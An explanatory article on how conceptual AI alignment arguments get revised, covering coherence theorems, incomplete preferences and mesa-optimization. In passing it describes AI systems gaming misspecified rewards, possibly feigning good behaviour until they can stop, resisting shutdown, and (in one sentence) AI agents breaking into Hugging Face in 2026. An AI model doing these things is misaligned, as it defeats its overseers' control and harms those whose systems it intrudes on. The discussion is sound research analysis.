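# How conceptual arguments about AI alignment are corrected, revised or abandoned

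## What is a conceptual argument about alignment, and what counts as correcting one?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what their developers and users intend, and also the research field that works on this problem. Much of the research is experimental, which means that people train a model and measure what it does. Other research consists of arguments about systems that did not yet exist. Some writers have argued that any sufficiently capable machine will act to maximize some quantity. Others have argued that training can produce a system with aims of its own, or that such a system would behave well until it could safely stop. Nobody could test these arguments when they first appeared, so people could only judge them by thinking them through.

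### Mathematical, empirical and conceptual questions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that people can make progress on by considering and debating arguments, even though nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for reaching it. Examples are whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory and whether a given language model is conscious. A conceptual argument is an argument about such a question.

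For contrast they name the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It was still open when they wrote, but it fell outside their definition because mathematicians agreed that a proof would settle it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, made up of Lean's users and the contributors to its mathematical library, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Human judgement was still needed to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and not some neighboring claim, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

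In arguments about AI, the difficulty is often in matching a formal statement to an informal idea. Cooper and colleagues count whether a formalization faithfully represents an intuitive concept as a conceptual question. People disagree about what an "agent" or a "goal" is, whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis is. A proof about a formal notion of agency applies to real machines only as far as that notion fits them.

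Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is an empirical question rather than a conceptual one, because researchers broadly agree on what sort of data would answer it, even if getting the answer takes decades and a great deal of money. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith draws a similar line based on how people evaluate a piece of work, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. He doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was an enormous conceptual advance, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. He does count a forecast about the future of AI, because nobody can look up the true answer at the time they have to judge the forecast. On this view, a claim can start as conceptual and become empirical later, which Carlsmith notes has happened to some early ideas about deceptive AI.

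Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, given how widespread and persistent disagreements are in philosophy, politics and futurism. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the worse possibility that human judgement is systematically flawed on some alignment tasks, in which case even agreement among researchers would be weak evidence that they were right. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful about the smaller task of judging an argument, which they hold is easier than judging its conclusion, especially when people see the argument next to those already made. In their rating exercise, people who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was true largely agreed, after discussion, on how strong the critique was. This is a single case from a small team, but nobody could correct a conceptual argument without some ability to judge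 an argument's strength.

### Terms from machine learning

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, the parameters. To train one, a developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual method for lowering the loss is gradient descent. At each step a program works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it. If θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size, the rule is

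θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Nobody writes down how the network is to do its task, and nothing in the rule refers to what the network is aiming at.

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did, and the training program adjusts the system to do better. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes two ways this can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the developer rewards the wrong thing. One system was meant to win a boat race in a video game but was rewarded for in-game points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is fine but the system learns something that fails in new surroundings. A system that had to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, and kept picking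 them up in places with no monsters. The survey also distinguishes whether developers use a reward signal in training from whether the resulting system itself has goals.

The shield collector also illustrates inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. As long as monsters are always present, "collect shields" and "collect shields when there are monsters" produce the same behavior and reward, so the reward alone cannot determine which one the system learns. Several of the best-known disputes about AI depend on guesses about this bias.

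A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. An expected utility maximizer picks the action a with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given the action and U(o) is its utility. Grace (2022) treats maximizing expected utility as one well-defined meaning of "goal-directed" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human existence. Grace points out that the computation is intractable, so every physical system, including people, can only approximate it.

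### Attacking an argument without an experiment

Suppose someone claims that every machine that plans ahead will resist shutdown. A chess program is a counterexample, because it plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop its owner from turning it off. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every machine. It is much weaker evidence against a claim about most machines or about what is likely, and claims about AI risk often take that form.

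People may also disagree about whether a case is a counterexample. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that a language model had written to definitions of everyday concepts. Agreement between two judges on whether a counterexample was valid ranged from 57% to 78%, depending on the pair. Under one definition, to accuse is to say that someone did something wrong, and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three judges accepted it. One thought that the mother was making an accusation and that the definition covered it, and the fifth found the definition ambiguous. There is little reason to expect counterexamples to definitions of "agent" or "deception" to be easier to judge.

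A parody argument keeps the form of its target but reaches a conclusion that everyone knows to be false. For example, someone might argue that nobody should release a new AI model because nobody can prove it is safe. By the same reasoning, nobody should sell a new loaf of bread, because nobody can prove that it is safe either. Grace parodies the whole case for existential risk by replacing AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that do not match humanity's and can do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to end the human species. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, or are not clever or coherent enough, but Grace answers that the original argument then has to include those differences. A parody usually gives good reason to think that some step has failed without identifying the step, so the defender has to find it.

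Other arguments depend on an unstated premise. "The model knows that its developers forbid theft, so it will not steal" holds only if the model acts on what it knows about their wishes. Grace finds that the step from having a goal to wanting to control everything assumes that the system cares a good deal about the distant future. A player who cares most about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to leave it and gather resources for better chess. Exposing a premise does not show that it is false, and the defender may be able to support it. Cooper and colleagues instructed their raters to give little credit to a critique that merely calls a claim unjustified, unless the claim is obviously suspect.

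An ambiguous term can do the same damage less visibly. The word "goal" changes meaning partway through this argument: a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, things with goals make plans, so a thermostat makes plans. Grace suspects that "goal-directed" changes meaning in the same way in the argument about AI. Economic pressure favors machines that reliably get something done, while the danger comes from machines that approach utility maximization. Buyers might be quite satisfied with a robot Grace imagines, which tidies a house dependably using a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and never looks for a new way to make houses tidy.

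Finally, someone may apply a valid theorem to a case outside its scope. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. This doesn't mean that nobody can tell whether a particular three-line program will stop. Bales and colleagues describe a similar worry about the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that subgoals such as acquiring resources are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Safety depends on the goals that future systems will actually have, and these may be untypical, so the thesis could be "true but irrelevant". They raise the same worry about the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's partly negative results on the thesis, which assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Real training may not resemble such a draw.

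### What a successful objection leaves standing

Refuting an argument removes one reason to believe its conclusion, and how much that matters depends on what other reasons there are. The scoring guide that Cooper and colleagues wrote for their raters quantifies this. Raters judge how badly a position would suffer if the attacked claims were false (centrality) and how far the critique refutes those claims (strength). The product of the two measures the damage to the position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z. The probability of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. A complete refutation of X lowers it to 50%, a loss of one third. If Y had only a 5% chance of being true, the same refutation would lower the probability of Z from 52.5% to 5%.

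Grace's list illustrates the restraint this calls for. After listing about fifteen objections, Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, because enough of the open questions might have answers that make AI dangerous. But Grace cannot see how anyone would conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

An objection can also correctly reject an argument for the wrong reason. One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique faults the first premise because it contains the word "ought". The three raters gave this critique a strength of zero or close to it, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique faults the second premise, which commits the speaker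 to doing whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do, and all three raters gave it full marks. An author who concedes that an argument "has problems" may therefore have conceded very little, so it helps to find out which step the concession concerns.

### What can happen to an argument afterwards

A correction is a change that an argument's author or users make to their claims because somebody pointed out a fault. Objections often produce no change.

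| Outcome | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The author stops asserting the argument | A dated concession, or a note added to the original text |
| Narrowing | The author keeps it for fewer cases or a weaker conclusion | An edited text with a new condition, or with "will" changed to "may" |
| Restatement | The author offers a new version meant to escape the objection | Two dated versions with different premises |
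| Replacement of the term | Writers drop a disputed word and use another | A changed definition, or an explanation of the new word |
| Standing disagreement | Both sides know the objection and neither moves | Later replies that discuss the objection and keep the claim |
| Silent drift | People come to rely on other arguments and nobody says that the old one failed | A fall in use with no concession on record |
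| Revival | The argument returns after a withdrawal or decline | New uses after a gap, perhaps with new evidence |

The word "because" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. An author who names the objection while changing the text leaves little doubt about the cause. A decline in an argument's use is much weaker evidence of correction, since people also stop repeating an argument when they get bored with it or when everyone they talk to already accepts it. People may also keep using an argument after the conditions that made it plausible have changed. Grace guesses that this happened with a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which held that leaving a single component out of human values could ruin the future. Grace suggests that the danger looked closer when people imagined writing values down by hand, and that readers kept the lesson after systems had begun to learn from examples.

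### Telling a repair from an evasion

Restatement is the hardest outcome to assess because good and bad restatements can look alike. Drucker and Mahowald gave their language models three rules for repairing a definition after a counterexample: do not switch to a different concept, do not make the definition trivial, and do not merely list exceptions. These rules also work well for arguments. Consider again the claim that every machine that plans ahead will resist shutdown, and the counterexample of the chess program. The defender could restrict the claim to "true planners" but count only machines that resist shutdown as true planners, which makes the claim trivial. Adding "except chess programs" merely lists an exception. A better reply would be that a machine has a reason to resist if its plans take account of its own off switch and shutdown would prevent something it aims at. This explains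 why the chess program does not resist. The new claim is also narrower than the original, so anyone applying it to future AI has to show that future AI will meet both conditions.

A practical test of a revised argument is to ask whether the new version was on record before the objection, and whether it supports the same conclusion just as strongly. If an equally strong version that escapes the objection was already in print, the critic attacked a weak form of the argument, and any correction should come from the people who repeated that form. If an equally strong version appeared only after the objection, it should be judged by whether its new premise has support apart from its usefulness in blocking the objection. A later version with a weaker conclusion is an honest narrowing if people then stop asserting the stronger conclusion, but an evasion if they defend the weaker one against critics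 and keep using the stronger one everywhere else.

The dates are usually easy to establish, but force is harder because it depends on what the original text meant. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of disagreements they could not easily resolve. Raters disagreed about whether a position already accounted for an objection, and even about the main conclusion of a blog post by Oesterheld, who was one of the raters. The wording of the original text is better evidence of its meaning than the author's memory, even when the author sincerely tells a critic "that is what I meant all along."

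## Do coherence theorems show that capable agents must maximize expected utility?

Many people who worry about advanced AI picture it as an expected utility maximizer. The coherence argument gives a reason to expect this even if nobody designs the AI that way. According to this argument, an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. A capable agent would not do that, so it will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

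The best-known version is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky starts with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person has a slice of mushroom, pays one cent to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom at no charge. The person now has mushroom again and is one cent poorer. If every swap cost a cent, a hundred rounds would cost three dollars.

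This is a money pump. Yudkowsky calls the behavior a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (keeping the first slice) does strictly better. No set of numbers fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion. Someone with any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would never pay to go in a circle, so the argument doesn't favor one ranking over another.

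### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The most familiar theorem in this area comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) became the main attack on the argument, gives its four conditions, or axioms:

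- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability.

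An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, doesn't change the ranking.

The pizza eater's preferences violate transitivity. Yudkowsky illustrates independence with a puzzle adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people in a separate group prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that U($1M) > 0.9 × U($5M). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × U($1M) > 0.45 × U($5M), which contradicts the second preference.

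Yudkowsky also turns this into a money pump. A switch starts at A, which gives the certain $1 million, and can be moved to B, which gives the 90% chance of $5 million. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets nothing or gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the player wins the toss, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the player pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

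Yudkowsky hedges parts of the case. A footnote describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and the essay names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and that a very intelligent machine might only look coherent to people who cannot spot its mistakes. But the essay also makes the much stronger claim that not being viewable as an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated ...". Critics have since asked whether any theorem supports that claim, and whether such a theorem would tell anyone much about AI.

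### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepted that a machine much smarter than people would look to them like an expected utility maximizer, but objected that we can't predict anything about its behavior from this. Whatever an agent does, it maximizes the utility function U, where U(h) = 1 if h is the complete history of the world that actually occurs, including everything the agent does, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

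Under such a function, even the pizza eater is a perfect maximizer, because the history with three swaps and a missing cent scores 1 and keeping the first slice scores 0. Katja Grace gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. A traveler who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up at the starting point with less money, but the airline has not exploited the traveler, who wanted the trip.

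Shah's own formula scored each step separately, giving one point whenever the agent took the action its policy prescribed. Suppose a robot's policy lets someone switch it off after three steps, for a total of three points. A robot that broke the policy once to disable the switch, then followed it for nine more steps, would score nine, so the function would favor a different robot from the one it was supposed to describe. Scoring the whole history as 1 or 0 fixes this and leaves the objection intact. A commenter pointed out the problem and Shah agreed, explaining that the original formula assumed an agent that runs forever.

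Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. If its motors were wired to a random number generator, the robot would have no aim, yet some utility function would count every twitch as optimal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reduces the reasoning to two premises: all behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. According to the reply, this argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

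The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not rule out the twitching robot, because the theorem starts from preferences over lotteries and an observer sees only what the agent does. In a fully predictable world there are no lotteries, and the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of histories. Any behavior fits a ranking that puts the actual history at the top. The theorem rules out more if utility may depend only on the state of the world at one moment, such as who holds which slice and how many cents. The pizza eater could not then be maximizing any such utility function. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would take this form, and it leaves out things that people care about, such as whether somebody kept a promise.

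Shah conceded that nobody would build the twitching robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and isn't part of the theorem. Shah also expected that a machine with an explicitly written utility function would usually pursue goals, and thought there were plausible arguments that developers would build goal-directed systems. Shah objected only to deriving the danger from mathematics. A fairly critical reviewer on the forum where Shah's essay appeared accepted this objection but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah replied that readers took away the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky had meant it.

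### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021) accepted that any behavior is consistent with maximizing some utility function but denied that this makes coherence irrelevant to how machines will behave. Even if coherence rules out no behavior, it can still make some behaviors more likely than others. Similarly, a fair coin can produce any sequence of a hundred tosses, but someone who knows the coin is fair can still be confident that it will not land heads ninety times.

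Grace's positive claim is that incoherence gives an agent a reason to change. An agent with conflicting preferences keeps losing things it wants, so it benefits from resolving the conflict in itself or in any successor it builds. Over time this would push agents toward coherence and, since they began with some vague interest in outcomes, toward pursuing outcomes more consistently. This claim is weaker than the one Shah attacked, as the word "force" in Grace's title suggests. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from April 2021, grants that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. It also limits the pressure to creatures whose own choices could thwart their preferences, which excludes the twitching robot because it has no such preferences.

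This repair is reasonable, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure is. A strong preference for particular histories is as coherent as a preference for money, so the effect depends on which preferences real machines start with. The power-seeking theorems address a related question, about what most reward functions favor. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied to Grace that a better probabilistic argument for coherence was not the main thing missing. If "maximizes expected utility" describes all behavior, it does not capture what people fear about goal-directed machines, and someone still needs to explain what does.

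### What the cited theorems assume

Thornley disputed the first step of the argument, which Shah had not challenged. For about fifteen years, people had written that theorems show an agent must act as an expected utility maximizer or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Thornley looked up the theorems they cited and found that none of them showed this.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
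|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they fit expected utility | No reference to losses |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | No reference to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a net loss | No constraint on preferences |
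| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | No reference to losses or preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for probabilities that rule nothing out | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky called the real argument, comes closest to showing that capable agents must maximize expected utility. But it starts from an agent that already satisfies two of the four axioms. Thornley traces the general claim to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive expected utility purely from a lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that any preferences without cycles must rank every option.

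Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent that sometimes picks X and sometimes picks Y need not be indifferent, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an eleventh dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but might still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, and no utility function represents its preferences, since giving the egg and the album equal utility would imply that the agent prefers the egg with the extra dollar.

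### Trading A for B for A-minus

Preferential gaps can lead to losses. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and can trade it for B. If it does, it can then trade B for A-minus. Neither trade goes against its preferences, so it might make both and end up with the egg alone when it could have kept the dollar too. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this case in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in a 2022 book that defends money-pump arguments for all four axioms.

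Unlike the pizza eater, whose preferences favor every swap, this agent could refuse either trade without going against any preference. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent refuses A-minus because it is worse than A. It keeps B, the album, which is no worse than A.

Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows which choices are coming, can reason backward from the end, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent can take A or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. To make the agent act against a preference, the rule would have to forbid B for being worse than A and leave only C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent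 would not have moved on.

The rule has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down and let options it can no longer get affect what it does now. It also needs to know what is coming. If it gives up A for B and then an accident destroys the album, leaving a choice between A-minus and something even worse, the rule forbids both, so it gives no guidance. The rule also removes some of the agent's freedom. After the first trade, the agent treats B as though it were better than A-minus, as an agent without the gap might. When a commenter asked whether the preferences would in effect become complete, Thornley replied that this would happen only after the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never occur.

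In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a different rule, under which an agent trades only for something strictly better than what it holds. This also blocks the loss, since the agent never gives up A for B. But Thornley points out that the rule fails when the second trade offers A-plus, an improved version of A. The agent misses A-plus because it refused the first trade.

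### Was it an error or an omission?

Many of the replies to *There are no coherence theorems* concerned its title. One commenter compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Kenneth Arrow's theorem rests on assumptions that not every voting system meets. Another objected that Thornley had chosen a narrow definition and then complained that nothing met it. This commenter preferred Yudkowsky's looser claim that if you are not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X, people can view you as having coherence property Y. Thornley answered that any choice of X and Y makes the claim either false or too weak for the argument about AI.

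The way the term "coherence theorem" is used supports both sides to some extent. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote the essay, covers theorems that connect incoherent behavior to dominated strategies, and also theorems that map coherent behavior onto some mathematical structure without referring to losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is of the second kind, so it is fair to call it a coherence theorem. But the argument about AI relies on capable agents avoiding losses, and a theorem that doesn't involve losses cannot supply that step.

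Shah replied with a small theorem. It assumes that an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, with a negative price if someone would have to pay it to move. It also assumes that no round trip loses the agent money. If the agent would pay $3 to go from world 1 to world 2 and $2 to go from world 2 to world 3, it must then demand at least $5 to return to world 1. So a ban on money pumps does constrain preferences. Thornley agreed, but noted that the theorem only excludes cycles and does not yield a utility function. Shah had already said that the setup assumes completeness, because the agent names a price for every pair of worlds.

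The two then found they agreed on the mathematics. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition strange. Thornley accepted that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must either act as an expected utility maximizer or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. Shah thought that people always leave out some conditions when they put a theorem into English, and that the important omission here was the assumption that the AI has preferences at all. That defense works for casual summaries but less well for Yudkowsky's sentence with "always" in it, because an agent with a preferential gap and a good memory appears to be a counterexample.

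Gustafsson objected to the rule itself. Once the agent has B, the fact that it could once have had A gives it no reason to refuse A-minus, which is no worse than B. Gustafsson's book treats it as a general principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, and had already criticized a rule like Thornley's. Thornley was willing to grant this for the sake of argument. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI concerns what machines will do, and a machine might follow the rule even if doing so is irrational. This is a good reply to anyone who says that advanced AI must have complete preferences. It does not show that AI will have incomplete ones, and Thornley does not claim that it does.

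Other commenters questioned completeness on practical grounds. Comparing every pair of options takes time and computing power, and an agent that hastily fills gaps in its preferences may create a cycle, which is worse than a gap. One asked who could run a money pump on a superintelligence.

### Would an agent close its own gaps?

Wentworth himself had made the best-known case for incomplete preferences. His *Why Subagents?* describes a committee, with markets as an example, in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. Such a committee has preferential gaps wherever its members disagree, yet it never trades its way to a result that is worse for all of them. Four months after Thornley's post, Wentworth and David Lorell argued against this view in *Why Not Subagents?* (June 2023). They concluded that the members would often do better by signing a contract in advance, which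 would tend to make the committee's preferences complete.

A committee has two members, each with a veto, and two possible trades. One trade raises the first member's utility by 3 and lowers the second's by 1, and the other does the reverse. Each member vetoes the trade that would hurt them, so neither goes through. But if both promise to accept whichever trade comes up, at a point when the two are equally likely, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. With that agreement in place, the committee behaves like a single agent that maximizes the sum of the two utilities.

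This is a better reason to expect completeness than the original money pump, because the committee wants to change and nobody has to trick it. It is also a case where an author publicly revised an earlier position. But the argument relies on the members foreseeing the trades, being able to bind themselves, and having sharp preferences of their own. An agent whose preference gaps do not come from an internal committee may have no members who could make such a contract.

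In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the philosopher Sami Petersen gives a formal rule for choosing among whole plans that lets an agent with gaps in its preferences avoid dominated outcomes. Petersen then asks how far following the rule would make the agent act as though the gaps had closed, an effect called trammelling, and finds that it is limited. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales reconstructs the argument that agents that avoid exploitation will maximize expected utility. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but that the way it fails is useful for deciding how to model advanced systems.

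Wentworth and Lorell returned to Shah's objection in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). They imagine an agent that moves step by step through a predictable world and cares only about the state at the end. Some behavior then fits no strict preference between end states. For example, the agent might be able to reach C or D on the last step from two different places, and pick C from one and D from the other. Assigning utility 1 to the actual history can't explain these choices, because utility may not depend on the route. The theorem shows that coherence can rule out some behavior, as they intended. Shah could accept the theorem and keep the objection, because the theorem assumes that the agent cares about end states, and Shah had asked for an argument for that assumption.

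Incomplete preferences may also be useful. When a commenter challenged Thornley to describe a highly capable and economically valuable system with incomplete preferences that did not seem foolish, Thornley replied, "Working on it." *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* followed in February 2024. In it, Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between two outcomes only if they run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent would have no preference between being shut down early and running for longer, so it would have less reason to resist shutdown. A further version, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, appeared in September 2025. The dispute about completeness matters to this proposal because the design would not last if capable agents necessarily filled the gaps in their preferences.

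### Coherence in language models

Economists have begun to treat coherence as something developers can measure and train for. The February 2026 version of *Revealed Rationality* proposes training penalties that are each zero exactly when some consistent set of beliefs or preferences could explain a model's answers. The paper presents them as an addition to other training signals, because coherence does not restrict which objective explains the behavior. A developer could therefore drive every penalty to zero and still not know the model's objective.

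The August version of *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger language models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals. The study gives some support to Grace's claim of a pressure toward coherence, at least as models grow. It also supports Shah's point, since the models could be coherent and still have the wrong goals. It is weaker evidence on completeness, because a model forced to choose between two options will choose one whether it has a preference or a gap, and only a test like the extra dollar can distinguish the two.

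### The positions in 2026

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Yudkowsky returned to Shah's objection and asked whether it was as serious as it looked. He argued that developers train AI systems on later outcomes, and that such training penalizes any strategy that goes in circles. It would therefore eliminate the strange preferences over histories that Shah's construction relies on. He cited the break-in as an example, reasoning that machines with arbitrary and circular preferences would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

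A commenter answered that this argument has two parts. The first is that AI systems will care about outcomes because of how people train them. The second is that sufficiently capable agents that care about outcomes will act like expected utility maximizers. Shah had said only that both are necessary. The commenter thought the first was probably true of future systems and that Yudkowsky had tended to assume it without argument. To illustrate, the commenter described a high school class running a pretend stock market in which the students care only about making the prices show funny numbers. They would pass up obvious profits without making any mistake by their own standards. Someone else replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that students who traded coherently would then set the prices.

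The appeal to training is a stronger argument than the one in the 2017 essay, which does not mention training. It is also a different kind of argument, because it depends on what developers reward and what models learn from those rewards. Unlike a theorem, it can be weakened by evidence. Shah's position already allowed for such an argument, since he held that coherence theorems alone do not establish danger from AI but that other arguments for expecting goal-directed systems may succeed. Thornley, who posts as EJT, has since defended the 2023 post against the charge of quibbling, replying that, "weak man or not", the argument as stated there had been prominent on the forum LessWrong for a long time.

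*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), by Ben Garfinkel, used the coherence arguments as an example of Yudkowsky's poor record. After comments from Shah and another reader, Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky could be read more favorably and wrote that a revised version would add caveats to the example or leave it out.

Yudkowsky has made no comparable change to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The copy online in August 2026 had no correction note and still contained, word for word, the passages that Thornley quoted in 2023. The sentence about dominated strategies also still included the word "always".

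## Did the theory of optimizers inside trained models (mesa-optimization) survive criticism?

No theorem shows that a machine will care about outcomes, so in the dispute over coherence Yudkowsky ended up appealing to what training does to a machine. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had already tried to explain how training could produce a machine with its own aims. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), they asked when a trained model would itself be an optimizer, and what it would then optimize for.

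They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. The definition concerns a system's internal workings, not its outward behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer. So is gradient descent, because it searches through parameter settings.

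Training can therefore involve two optimizers. The training process is the base optimizer. If the model it produces also searches, that model is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that the paper gives as the opposite of "meta". Developers choose the base objective, such as a reward for reaching a door, but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to work well in training.

If every door in the training mazes is red, a model that searches for routes to doors will earn the same reward as a model that searches for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second model will skillfully navigate to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, and "outer alignment" for the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers want.

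The paper's best-known illustration was human evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, but it produced people who care about food, company and sex, and who sometimes decide not to have children. A footnote described this as an evocative analogy that its authors did not expect to survive intense scrutiny.

### Why training might produce a search

The paper's more careful argument concerns variety. Suppose a model must handle N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can either tune the model's responses to each situation in advance or build a general search that works out a response on the spot. The authors measured this effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. If training has P bits to spend, and building a search worth x bits costs f(x) of them, each situation gets a total of

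(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose that giving the model a 10-bit search uses 200 of them. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while tuning plus search gives 800/10 + 10 = 90, so tuning alone is better. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives each one only 10 bits, while tuning plus search gives 800/100 + 10 = 18. Adding search is better here because tuning has to be divided among all the situations, while the model can use its full search in every one.

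A second argument was that search is compact. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a short program that can solve any maze, so a training method that favors simple models might produce the program even if the training data contained only one maze.

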